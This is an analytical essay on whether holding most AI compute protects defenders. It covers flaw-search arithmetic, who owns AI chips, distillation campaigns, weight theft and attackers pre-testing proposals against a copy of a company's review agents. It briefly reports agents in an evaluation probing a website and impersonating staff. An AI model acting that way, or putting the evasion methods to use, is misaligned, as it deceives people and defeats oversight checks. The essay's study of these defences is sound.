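| The same | 1% | 1 |
| 10 times | 10% | 9 |
| 100 times | 63% | 37 |
| 1,000 times | 99.995% | 0.05 |

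Brian's share of the compute stays the same, but a hundredfold improvement in testing is disastrous for him, while a thousandfold improvement nearly solves his problem. An honest majority of compute is therefore compatible with either outcome.

Garfinkel and Dafoe thought that automated searches for software flaws could help either attackers or defenders in the short run. In the long run, they expected these searches to favour defence decisively if defenders could find a large majority of the flaws in their software faster than new ones appeared. AI agents now write a lot of software as well as searching it for flaws, so more compute may also introduce new flaws faster.

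### How complete are the searches?

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment that used Mythos Preview in two ways to look for vulnerabilities in open-source software. In one, independent agents each searched a part of the code that the researchers had assigned. In the other, 45 agents shared a forum, chose where to look across 15 projects and reviewed each other's findings. A separate agent decided which of the group's findings were new and valid.

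The independent agents found 21 vulnerabilities using 6.5 million tokens, and the coordinated group found 266 using 27 million. These totals aren't directly comparable, because about half of the group's findings were outside the core directories where the independent agents had been told to look. Within those directories, the two methods found similar numbers of vulnerabilities per token.

The two searches had only 12 vulnerabilities in common. If the coordinated group had been the defender and the independent agents the attacker, the defender would have used 81 per cent of the tokens and still missed 9 of the attacker's 21 vulnerabilities, even though both sides ran the same model. In the search model, missing that proportion corresponds to a *D* of only about 0.85. This is a very rough estimate, because the numbers are small and the two sets of agents had different instructions.

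The coordinated group also kept finding vulnerabilities at a roughly constant rate. In the search model, the rate falls as flaws run out, reaching a twentieth of its initial value when *D* reaches 3. A constant rate suggests that the search was far from complete, and at that stage more searching by both sides helps attackers.

### Searching first

The search model gives the defender a head start, which is realistic for some software because its makers can search the code before releasing it. Organisations can also test their own systems in private. When AISI tried several AI models on a copy of its own systems, each found something worth patching, and the models had different strengths.

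Extra compute helps the defender much less without a head start. Suppose both sides start at the same moment and search until they have found all 100 flaws. If the defender searches three times as fast, the attacker finds 25 flaws first on average, compared with three when the defender has a head start. If the defender searches six times as fast, the attacker still finds 14 first, compared with 0.16. The attacker's share of the flaws equals its share of the searching, so a majority of compute lets the defender find most of the flaws first, but a bare majority would leave almost half to the attacker.

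A flaw also stays open until somebody installs the fix. With an effort of 6, the defender finds all but about 0.25 of the 100 flaws. If a tenth of the fixes have not been installed when an attacker with an effort of 1 arrives, about ten flaws are open and the attacker can expect to find 6.5 of them. That is forty times as many as if the defender had installed every fix, and more searching by the defender would not close the flaws still awaiting fixes.

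Faster searching may lengthen the queue of bugs awaiting repair. Ross Anderson joked that Brian would send Microsoft so many bug reports that it would start to ignore them. Anthropic's experiment counted the vulnerabilities found, so it doesn't show whether developers could repair 266 vulnerabilities as quickly as agents reported them.

### When both sides have the same blind spots

When the company's agents voted, shared errors only hurt the company. In a search for flaws, shared errors also limit an attacker who runs the same model. Suppose the model can't detect five of the 100 flaws, however long it searches. A defender with an effort of 6 finds nearly all of the other 95 but leaves those five open. An attacker with the same model and an effort of 1 can't detect those five either, so it would find only about 0.15 flaws on average. With the same effort, a skilled human hacker or an attacker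 whose different model can detect the five would find 3.3 on average. Garfinkel and Dafoe likewise conclude that the defender gains when the two sides' discoveries overlap more.

The programmer antirez thinks such limits matter more than the amount of compute. In reply to the comparison with proof of work, he points out that enough hashing will always solve a Bitcoin puzzle, whereas repeated runs of one model eventually stop producing new ideas. After that, the model's intelligence sets the limit. His example is a bug in the operating system OpenBSD that arises from three problems, each of which looks harmless alone. The code fails to check where a range of data starts, a number can overflow, and a branch can run when it never should. The weaker models he tried sometimes reported one of these problems but didn't understand how they combined to produce the bug. He concludes that better models,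 and earlier access to them, will win.

This evidence comes from one programmer's trials on one bug. But in Anthropic's experiment, a group of agents running Opus 4.8, another Anthropic model, found only 41 vulnerabilities, compared with 266 for a group running Mythos Preview. The two groups may not have used the same number of tokens. If antirez is right, holding most of the compute protects much better against an attacker with the same model than against one with a better model.

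Having the same model also helps the attacker predict which flaws the defenders will find, because copies of a model can make the same choices. When Anthropic asked 30 agents running one model to build a game, 18 gave a new code branch exactly the same name. An attacker could run the company's model with the instructions the company probably uses, see which flaws it finds, and then look for others with different prompts or tools. The search model would underestimate this attacker because it treats the attacker's search as random.

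Schroeder de Witt and colleagues describe security games, which are game-theory models where a defender commits to a plan and the attacker then chooses the best response to it. The defender responds by randomising, and researchers deployed a system that does this at Los Angeles International Airport, based on such a game. The company could similarly vary its agents' prompts and starting points, so that an attacker with the same model can't simply repeat the search.

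### What more tokens buy an attacker

Finding a flaw is only part of an attack, and AISI has measured how much compute helps with the rest. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for ten models on 71 short hacking tasks, with up to 50 million tokens per attempt. All ten were still improving at that limit. On the 32-step network attack, three of five models were still improving at 100 million tokens. The oldest of the five levelled off, probably because it had reached the limit of its ability. A newer version of Mythos Preview than the one Breunig discussed also levelled off, after completing most of the steps on average. So his premise that models keep making progress holds for most models but not for the strongest one in this test.

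The gains come slowly, however. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* finds that progress rises with the logarithm of the number of tokens, so each equal step forward takes several times as many tokens as the last. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59 per cent. An attacker with a tenth of the tokens is therefore much more than a tenth as capable, so defenders can't count on keeping attackers weak by holding most of the compute. AISI's *More compute, more capability* measures the best models by the length of hacking task, in human working time, that they complete 80 per cent of the time. This was about 14 hours with 50 million tokens per task, and still about two hours with a twentieth of that budget.

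An attacker also needs a minimum amount of compute, regardless of how much anyone else has. No model that AISI tested finished the network attack when given fewer than 30 million tokens. At Breunig's price, that many tokens would cost about $3,750, which many criminals could afford. Crosley's *Cybersecurity Is Proof of Work* reports that, by AISI's count, an open-weight model, Kimi K3, had also finished the attack in one of ten attempts by July 2026. At that success rate, an attacker making ten independent attempts would have about a 65 per cent chance of succeeding at least once, however many copies of Kimi K3 defenders were running elsewhere.

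These tests are easier than real attacks, though. AISI says its simulated networks lack some security features of real ones, and it describes Mythos Preview's success as evidence about small, weakly defended systems that an attacker has already entered. In *The worst truism in information security*, Gaynor objects to the saying that attackers need only one vulnerability while defenders must be perfect. He argues that the saying reduces a security team's job to finding and fixing bugs, and implies that anything short of perfection is worthless.

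He has a point, because an intruder has to avoid detection at every step. If defenders have a 10 per cent chance of noticing the intruder at each of 32 steps, independently, the intruder gets through unnoticed only about 3 per cent of the time. The company could use its extra compute to watch for intruders as well as to search for flaws, if its monitoring works. But in AISI's test of its own systems, a basic commercial alerting system didn't flag anything the AI agents did as a security event. William Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, points out that attackers who run many agents in parallel can also do more before defenders respond.

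### Where there is nothing to patch

Defenders have an unusual advantage with code, because they can search a private copy for flaws and then send one fix to every user. Fraud and persuasion are harder to defend against because they target people. A company can't test its employees in advance against every story they might believe, and convincing one employee that a message is a scam doesn't protect the others.

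Suppose a scammer uses AI to write a million messages, and one in 10,000 works, which makes 100 victims. A filter that stops 90 per cent of the messages reduces that to ten, but the scammer can get back to 100 by sending ten times as many. Unlike an installed patch, which keeps working however often attackers try the old flaw, the filter has to judge every new message. The balance of compute always matters here, and defenders never reach the point where they have found everything. The later, defensive stage of Garfinkel and Dafoe's scaling depends on a limited number of openings to cover.

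Extra compute may also help less in these areas. AISI found that it helps most when agents can check their own work, for example by running code or testing an exploit, and helps little when feedback is weak. On HealthBench, which grades answers in medical conversations, every model's score levelled off within the usual budget of 16,000 tokens. On Humanity's Last Exam, McFadyen and colleagues let models answer each question repeatedly. This raised the success rate by 25 percentage points if the models learned whether each answer was right, but by only 9 if they didn't. Neither test involves persuasion, so this evidence is indirect. It may understate what scammers gain, since a scammer gets feedback whenever a victim pays, while the victim may not learn of the fraud until much later.

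AI agents can be deceived too. Anthropic had an agent choose between options, such as which route to take, using reports from four other agents, one of which sometimes lied. The agent wasn't warned that a source might be unreliable, but it could in principle have spotted the liar by comparing reports. As the lies became more frequent, the accuracy of the weakest models fell to about 62 per cent, while Mythos 5, a newer model, stayed near 85 per cent. Extra copies of a weaker model would probably believe the same lies if they read the same four reports.

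## Who owns and controls AI compute

Zuckerberg assumes that defenders have more compute than attackers. This is partly checkable, because a few companies make nearly all of the world's AI chips and report their revenue to investors. Their reports show that a few large American companies own most of the chips, but contain much less information about who uses them and for what.

### Three companies own more than half

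Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on the AI industry, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. It measures compute in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same peak speed. Chip makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025.

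Most of the figures below come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) and Network World's *Google owns the most AI compute, and it built it its way* (2026). The figures for CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, and xAI, now part of SpaceX, come from Epoch AI's *Methodology*.

| Owner, end of 2025 | H100-equivalents | Share of 20 million |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 5 million | 25% |
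| Microsoft | just under 3.5 million | 17% |
| Amazon | 2.5 million | 12–13% |
| Meta | 2.25 million | 11% |
| Oracle | just over 1 million | 5% |
| All Chinese companies (official purchases) | just over 1 million | 5% |
| CoreWeave | 0.85 million | 4% |
| xAI | 0.55 million | 3% |
| Everyone else | about 3.3 million | 17% |

The Nakamoto coefficient, which blockchain researchers use to measure concentration, is the smallest number of parties that together hold more than half of a resource. For AI compute it is three, because Google and Microsoft together hold about 42 per cent and Amazon brings the total to just under 55 per cent. Many of the designs in earlier sections fail once malicious participants hold a third, and Google plus any one of Microsoft, Amazon or Meta would reach that share.

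### How good the estimates are

Epoch AI uses chip makers' revenue to estimate how many chips they sold, then estimates how many went to each buyer. The second step is hardest for Nvidia, which makes most of the world's AI chips but doesn't publish what each customer buys. Nvidia has said that its largest four or five customers account for about half of its data-centre revenue. Epoch AI splits that half using financial analysts' estimates, then checks the result against what each buyer spent on equipment and buildings. It repeats the calculation many times with different plausible inputs and reports the range that contains the middle 90 per cent of the results.

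For Google's own chips, that range runs from 3.1 million to 4.5 million H100-equivalents, with a central estimate of almost 4 million. Even at the bottom of the range, the three largest owners would have about 53 per cent of the world total, because that total would shrink too. The result is more sensitive to how Nvidia's chips are divided. If Microsoft, Amazon and Meta each had a fifth less than the table shows and smaller companies had the difference, ownership would be almost as concentrated, with four companies needed for a majority instead of three.

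The estimates cover data-centre chips from Nvidia, Google, AMD, Amazon and Huawei since 2022. They exclude older chips, gaming graphics cards, ordinary computers, and the chips that Meta and Microsoft design. Epoch AI believes the estimates still capture the vast majority of dedicated AI computing power, which is probably right. However, an attacker with a small open-weight model may need only the kind of hardware they exclude.

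Secret government systems are harder to account for. Chips a government bought through an ordinary supplier would be included in the world total under "everyone else", but chips from an undisclosed factory would be missing. The Federal Reserve (2026), which uses Epoch AI's data on large computing systems, treats the Chinese figures as lower bounds because so little is public about China's computing infrastructure.

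Peak speed is also an imperfect measure of how many agents a chip can run, because that number depends on memory and the connections between chips too. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. The owners of the newest chips may therefore have a larger share of the capacity for running agents than the table suggests.

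The figures in the table will also go out of date quickly. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has been growing by a factor of about 2.5 a year. If the total stock grows at that rate, 60 per cent of the world's compute at the end of 2026 will be less than a year old, and a group that started the year with 55 per cent and bought nothing would end it with 22 per cent. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom, which supplies Google's chips, shipped enough of them to equal 2 million H100s, or two fifths of the compute Google had owned nine months earlier.

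### Where the chips are

Customs records show that AI compute is also concentrated by country. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72 per cent of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including the chips China makes itself. The American share almost matches that of the five largest owners, but this is partly a coincidence, because those companies also have data centres abroad and other companies have chips in America. An older Epoch AI estimate, based on known clusters of chips in May 2025, put the American share at about three quarters and China's at 15 per cent.

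China's share of AI compute is 5, 10 or 15 per cent, depending on the method. Smuggling explains some of the difference. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips to China, and Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents through 2025, with a median of 660,000. Adding the median to official purchases raises China's share to between 8 and 9 per cent, and adding the highest figure raises it to about 13 per cent. Even the highest estimate of China's share is far too low to change which country has the majority.

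The smuggling matters more as evidence of how easily owners can hide chips. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, allegedly held tens of thousands fewer chips in its data centres than it had ordered. As the section on distributed systems explained, a rule that a decision needs "two thirds of the compute" requires a trustworthy register of who has how much. Several hundred thousand chips seem to have gone missing even though the American government had a strong interest in knowing where they went.

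### Owner, tenant and user

The owner of a chip often has little to do with the agent running on it. Google might own the chip, Anthropic might rent it and run a model on it, and one of Anthropic's customers might use that model for an agent. Epoch AI's ownership figures count such a chip as Google's, according to its *FAQ*. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use.

In 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, an xAI data centre with about 300,000 H100-equivalents. The deal moved a large block of compute from one AI developer to a competitor without changing the ownership figures.

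Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five leading developers were using at the end of 2025, before that deal:

| Developer | H100-equivalents in use | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
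| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

The five developers together used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Their share of the world's compute depends on how long buyers take to install their chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) calculates that about 16 million H100-equivalents were running if installation takes three months, and about 12 million if it takes six. The five developers would have had 38 per cent in the first case and 51 per cent in the second. A majority therefore takes at least five users, and probably more, compared with three owners.

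Most of this compute may not be running agents. In 2025, OpenAI spent about half of its compute on research and training models. Google and Meta use many of their chips to choose which posts, videos and advertisements people see. Chips used in these ways add nothing to a vote among agents or a search for software flaws unless their owners divert them from the work that pays for them.

Attackers can use all their chips to run agents, so they could hold a majority of agent compute while owning a minority of chips. Suppose they hold 10 per cent of the world's chips and use them all for agents, while everyone else uses only a tenth of theirs that way. The attackers then have 10 units of agent compute to the honest parties' 9. The figure of a tenth is invented because there are no public data on what share of compute runs agents, and the honest-majority assumption can't be tested properly without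 them.

### When the owner is honest and the agent is not

Whoever directs the agents running on rented chips controls how that compute is used, and that person may be a criminal who paid the normal price. An honest cloud company can therefore still supply compute to the dishonest side.

Attackers can also hijack compute without paying for it. Someone who steals the password to a company's computing account can run their own agents on the machines that ran the company's agents. Stealing Anthropic's credentials could give an intruder some of the 1.2 million H100-equivalents that Anthropic uses, and taking over the software that manages Google's data centres could give access to up to 5 million. The honest side loses whatever compute the attackers hijack, so if honest parties hold 55 per cent of the total and attackers hold 45, the attackers need to hijack only a little more than 5 per cent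 of the total to gain a majority.

AI agents can behave dishonestly even when nobody who supplies or uses the compute intends harm. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* describes three incidents in October 2026, involving the company Trajectory Labs, in which AI agents probed Epoch AI's website and impersonated staff. The agents were taking part in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether AI systems do what people intend. They reached no private data. Any count of compute by owner or by customer would have classified the compute these agents used as honest.

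### Is concentration good for security?

Concentration makes it very expensive for an outsider to gain a majority of compute. According to Epoch AI, one of Nvidia's Blackwell chips is worth about 2.5 H100-equivalents and costs at least $30,000. Matching the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 would take 8 million Blackwells, which would cost about $240 billion, not including buildings and electricity. No criminal group has that much money, and the few manufacturers who could fill the order would notice it.

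Having a few large owners has other advantages. They are well known, can afford good security teams, and have a lot to lose. An honest majority of the world's compute could also survive the failure of any one of them. If Google and Microsoft both turned malicious, the other owners would still have about 58 per cent of the compute, although some of them might be malicious too.

But this argument assumes that the companies fail independently. Suppose each of the three largest has a 1 per cent chance of being compromised in a given year. If the failures are independent, all three fail in the same year with a probability of one in a million. If there is also a one-in-a-thousand chance of something that compromises all three together, the risk is about a thousand times higher. These probabilities are invented, but the arithmetic is the same as for agents that share a blind spot, and the three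 companies do have a lot in common:

| What to count | How many make a majority |
|---|---|
| Companies that own AI chips | Three (Google, Microsoft and Amazon) |
| Developers that use them | Five or more |
| Countries where the chips are | One (the United States) |
| Companies that design them | One (Nvidia) |
| Companies that manufacture them | One (TSMC) |

The last two rows use Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), which reports that Nvidia's chips provide more than 60 per cent of the world's AI compute and that TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes almost every leading AI chip. Neither company can simply log in to the chips it has sold. A flaw in Nvidia's designs could still expose most of the world's AI compute at once, though Google would suffer less than its competitors because it mainly uses its own designs. The American government has more direct power because the five largest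 owners are all American companies and must obey its laws.

A dominant owner can also do harm by refusing service. Levy, an analyst quoted in Network World, says the hyperscalers' influence over prices, terms and availability is hard to ignore when customers have nowhere else to go. Some governments are trying to reduce their dependence by supporting domestic data centres. Nvidia calls these projects "sovereign AI", and they brought in about 15 per cent of its data-centre revenue in 2025.

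The same concentration can undermine a group of agents that looks independent. Suppose ten unrelated firms each supply one of the company's ten agents, and the vote can tolerate three malicious agents. If the firms rent their machines from three cloud companies, at least one of them must host four or more agents. An intruder who controls that cloud could take over all of its agents and break the guarantee. With four clouds, the firms could avoid this by placing no more than three agents on each, but somebody would have to check where each agent runs. Similarly, Bitcoin has many miners, but most of them work through a few pools, as a later section describes.

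### Winning globally and losing locally

Even if honest parties control most of the world's compute, an attacker can control most of the compute in a particular system. Suppose a company weights votes by compute, lets anyone join, and runs ten agents, each on a rented H100. At $2 an hour per H100, the rental price Epoch AI assumes for 2025, the company pays $20 an hour. An attacker can rent eleven for $22 an hour and win every vote with less than a millionth of the world's compute.

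The problem gets worse as honest parties spread out. If attackers hold a share *a* of the world's compute and honest parties divide the rest evenly among *S* services, attackers who concentrate on one service outspend everyone there when

$$a > \frac{1-a}{S}.$$

If honest compute is split evenly among at least 100 services, attackers with 1 per cent of the world's compute have more than any single service. Honest parties have 99 times as much compute in total, but each service has at most 0.99 per cent of the world's compute. The attackers can concentrate all of theirs on one service while most of the honest compute is at the others.

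Honest parties could in principle move their compute to wherever an attack is happening. Cloud computing makes this much easier than moving physical machines, but someone still has to notice the attack in time, find spare chips and pay for them. Google has no obvious reason to lend a small online market a thousand chips because a stranger is outbidding the market's users. A service that admits only known participants avoids this problem because an attacker can't buy votes there, so its safety depends on its membership list rather than on honest parties holding most of the world's compute.

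### What anyone can see

Cloud companies know, at least nominally, who pays them. According to Epoch AI, American export rules generally allow Chinese customers to rent advanced chips located outside China, subject to limits on use and checks against sanctions lists. These checks may stop a customer who is already on a list, but they won't stop one who uses a front company or somebody else's account. The location of the chips doesn't reveal much about who is using them either, because people can use AI chips remotely, as compute policy researcher Lennart Heim points out in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*.

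How much a provider can see of its customers' work depends on what it sells. A company that rents out whole machines can measure how busy they are and how much data they send, but an agent looking for flaws to repair keeps a chip as busy as one looking for flaws to exploit. A company that runs the model for its customers can also read their prompts and the model's answers, which is much more useful. However, an attacker can divide the job among several providers so that none sees anything suspicious, much as the attacker in an earlier section split the writing of vulnerable code between two models. Attestation, which a later section covers, can show which software a machine is running but not what its user is trying to achieve.

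Reporting rules don't fill the gap. Much of what outsiders know about compute comes from company accounts, which are written for investors. The EU's AI Act requires developers to notify the European Commission of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, but this counts only the computation used to train a model and doesn't cover the agents that people later run with it.

A provider could estimate the share of malicious agents among its customers by sampling sessions. If it examined 1,000 randomly chosen sessions and found no malicious ones, it could be 95 per cent confident that they made up less than 0.3 per cent of the total. But this assumes its reviewers recognise every malicious session they see. If they recognise only one in ten, the same result is consistent with a share of up to 3 per cent. The provider would also have to weight the sessions by the compute they used, because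 a few very large ones could use more than all the rest combined.

Nobody can do the same for the whole world, since no one has access to a random sample of it. No provider can observe people who run open-weight models on their own machines. Even the estimates of total compute are too rough to reveal a large attacker. The range for Google DeepMind alone is about 1.5 million H100-equivalents wide, roughly five times the compute of Colossus 1.

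## How attackers obtain the models that defenders use

The balance between attackers and defenders depends on the models they run as well as the number of chips they own. Defenders with a better model get more out of each chip, so their effective majority may be larger than their share of chips. But attackers can download that model, rent it, steal it or train an imitation of it, and the defenders may then lose this extra advantage.

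### What copying changes

Training a leading model takes an enormous amount of computation, but the developer has to do it only once. Each further copy needs little more than the compute to run it. Attackers who want to double their chips, however, have to buy, rent or hijack as many again. Defenders can therefore lose a lead in models in an afternoon, far faster than they could lose a lead in chips.

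Suppose defenders hold a share *c* of the compute, and each unit does *m* times as much useful work with their model as with the attackers' model. The defenders' share of effective capacity is then

$$\frac{cm}{cm + (1-c)}.$$

If defenders have 80 per cent of the compute and a model four times as effective as the attackers', they have 3.2 units of capacity to the attackers' 0.2, or about 94 per cent of the total. If the attackers copy the model, their capacity quadruples to 0.8 units without buying more chips, and the defenders' share falls to 80 per cent.

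The attackers may also have the better model. With a fifth of the compute and a model five times as effective, they have 1 unit to the defenders' 0.8, which is about 56 per cent of the total. In general, attackers draw level when their model is *c*/(1 − *c*) times as effective as the defenders':

| Defenders' share of the compute | Advantage in models that attackers need to draw level |
|---|---|
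| 55% | 1.2 times |
| 80% | 4 times |
| 90% | 9 times |
| 99% | 99 times |

A bare majority of compute gives very little protection against a better model. But defenders can copy models too, and if they obtain the attackers' model, their share returns to *c*.

### Downloading an open-weight model

Anyone can legally download an open-weight model, usually for free. If the company's ten agents run one, an attacker can run the same model. Customers can reach a closed model only through its developer's servers, so if the agents run one of those, an attacker who relies on downloads has to use an older or weaker model.

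AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* report a lag, which is how long ago the best closed models were about as good as the best open ones are now. AISI ran the hacking tasks and the network attack in the table below, and Epoch AI compiled the two indices.

| What the test measures | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|
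| General ability (index, January to May 2026) | The best at each point | 4 months on average |
| Hacking ability (index, October 2026) | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| Short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| Short hacking tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 5 months |
| 32-step network attack | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |

AISI measured a lag in hacking ability of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025, so the gap seemed to be closing. Epoch AI's later figure doesn't continue that trend, but it comes from different tests. AISI also warned that its result didn't predict whether open models would match the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

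The evidence since then is mixed. Kimi K3 finished AISI's network attack within about three months of Mythos Preview. But it was far behind the leading American models when AISI and its American counterpart tested whether models could exploit known flaws in the Chrome browser, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. It also helped with the attacks without objecting.

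*How far behind are open models* compares public tests with private ones, whose questions developers can't prepare for, and suggests that open models lag almost twice as far behind closed ones as public tests indicate. But the private tests may exaggerate the gap if the testers used outside hosting companies that ran the open models badly.

The effect of a lag on effective capacity depends on how fast models improve. Suppose, for illustration, that the best model becomes ten times as effective each year. A six-month lead then multiplies defenders' capacity by about 3.2, so defenders with 80 per cent of the compute and the newest closed model would have 93 per cent of the effective capacity. This lead could last for years, since open and closed models both keep improving.

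This advantage could last only for defenders who upgrade often, though. If the company replaces its model once a year, its model is a year old just before each replacement, while an attacker can download one equivalent to the best of six months ago. The attacker's model is then 3.2 times as effective, so the company's 80 per cent of the compute gives it only 56 per cent of the capacity. For many organisations, the delay in upgrading may matter more than the lag between open and closed models.

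A single number for effectiveness is also misleading because results differ widely between tasks. AISI compared the costs of two models on the tasks that both solved every time. Opus 4.5, a closed model, cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open model, cost $0.28, so an attacker could complete about 45 times as many of these tasks with V4-Pro for the same money. On tasks too hard for V4-Pro, spending more would not have helped. An older or weaker model can therefore be the better buy for routine attacks, although prices don't measure computation directly.

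An attack that would once have been difficult can also become routine. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3 wrote working exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each, starting from security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet shipped to users. The researchers used an open-weight model, so no provider could have seen what they were doing or cut them off. An attacker may not need a data centre either. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on consumer graphics cards match the performance of the best models within a year.

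### Renting access under false names

The developer of a closed model chooses its customers, but it knows most of them only as accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes proxy services that resell access to Claude in countries where Anthropic doesn't sell it. One of these services ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, and when Anthropic banned an account, another replaced it. This is a Sybil attack in which the false identities gain access to a model instead of votes.

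Spreading requests over many accounts makes each account look ordinary. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* reports Anthropic's claim that Moonshot, the maker of Kimi, passed almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude in ten days through 5,380 fraudulent accounts. That averages fewer than six requests per account per day, which no reasonable limit on individual accounts would stop. Anthropic has to look for patterns across accounts, such as shared payment methods or requests that arrive at the same times.

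Other attackers use the model directly in an attack. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) covers six months in which the company disrupted hacking operations that used Claude, run by suspected state-backed groups, criminals and politically motivated individuals. The report covers operations that Anthropic noticed, so it doesn't show how many the company missed. The next section describes an earlier case, the GTG-1002 campaign. In written testimony to a US Senate committee, Toner (2026) says the leading companies have had mixed success in detecting and preventing misuse. She adds that they face a trade-off, since stricter checks make a product harder for everyone to use.

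An attacker who rents a model can use the newest one without delay, but only until the provider notices. The attacker never has the model file and has to start again after a ban.

### Training on a stronger model's answers

Distillation lets a developer with temporary access to a stronger model build a model it can keep. The developer collects the stronger model's answers to many questions and trains its own model to reproduce them. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), this transfers skills cheaply and with little loss of performance, and developers routinely do it to make smaller versions of their own models. Anthropic and OpenAI object to competitors distilling their models without permission.

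In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of distilling Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It counted over 150,000 exchanges by DeepSeek, over 3.4 million by Moonshot and over 13 million by MiniMax. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes a smaller campaign that began in July 2026 and targeted protected reasoning, the private working that a model writes before it answers. On 24 and 25 July, more than 4,000 users sent 16,000 requests that followed one extraction pattern, though OpenAI didn't say how many succeeded.

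Outsiders can't fully check these accusations. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, notes that OpenAI gave no hard evidence linking part of the campaign to Moonshot, which has denied building its models through distillation. The accusers also compete with the companies they accuse, and Anthropic uses the campaigns to argue for export controls on chips.

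In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI support the accusations, naming six companies and calling distillation the core of their strategy. But some of the dates conflict with the models' release dates. The agencies list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled by mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, although OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and DeepSeek released R1 early that year. The agencies may mean later versions of R1 and V3, but they don't say so.

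The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* reports Anthropic's claim that Z.ai took hacking skills from American models while developing GLM-5.3. Z.ai then released the weights. If such accusations are broadly right, distillation contributes to the supply of open models, and criminals who could never have run a distillation campaign themselves have benefited from one. The original model's safeguards don't automatically transfer with the skills.

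A distilled model only imitates the original, and how well it does so depends on what the distiller can collect. In an internal OpenAI study, models trained on exact reasoning generally did better on hacking tests than models trained on summaries of it, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks*. This is why both companies now concentrate on hiding the reasoning.

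Anthropic and OpenAI report large improvements in preventing distillation. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) estimates that new methods cut the data distillers harvest by 90 to 99 per cent. A distiller making the same effort would need between ten months and eight years to collect what used to take a month, and by then the target model would be out of date. In OpenAI's tests, the success rate of one type of extraction fell from 54 per cent against GPT-6 Astra to 0.2 per cent against GPT-6.2 Astra. At those rates, 16,000 requests would yield about 8,600 pieces of reasoning from the older model and about 32 from the newer one.

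These figures come from the companies themselves, and Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs* notes that Anthropic doesn't know how long its defences will hold against new techniques. Distillers can also switch to another company's models. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* relays a report, based on anonymous sources, that Chinese developers turned to OpenAI after Anthropic tightened its defences. Nobody has verified this, but switching would make sense, since a distiller needs only one good model to copy. The defences also can't undo past distillation.

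### Stealing the weights

Stealing a model would give an attacker an exact copy with no training and no lag, even if the developer had decided not to release it. The American think tank CNAS (2026) treats industrial espionage, distillation and acquiring more chips as separate ways for Chinese developers to catch up.

There is much less public evidence of theft than of distillation. In the July campaign, for example, OpenAI says the operators obtained reasoning by manipulating the model's responses, without compromising a database. A theft might never become public, because the developer would still have its copy of the file and the thief would have no reason to disclose the theft.

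The file is also small enough to move quickly. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, and an ordinary office connection of one gigabit per second can send that in a little over two hours. A developer may slow the transfer by limiting how much data can leave its machines, but it has to keep that limit working all the time. In the earlier example, a single theft would cut the defenders' share of capacity from 94 per cent to 80 per cent.

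### Practising in private

An attacker with a private copy can also test an attack on the defenders' model before using it, and nobody will see the failures.

Suppose the company's ten agents wrongly approve one harmful proposal in a thousand, and the company bans anyone who has ten proposals rejected. An attacker without a copy of the agents' model has about a 1 per cent chance of getting a harmful proposal approved before being banned. With a copy, the same attacker can test 3,000 proposals privately, has a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one that passes, and can submit only that one.

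The attacker would also have to guess the agents' instructions and tools, and a proposal that passes once may not pass again. But runs of the same model tend to agree, as an earlier section showed, so a proposal that passes repeatedly in the attacker's own tests will probably pass at the company too. Attackers can also practise on a rented model if they are willing to let the provider see their attempts.

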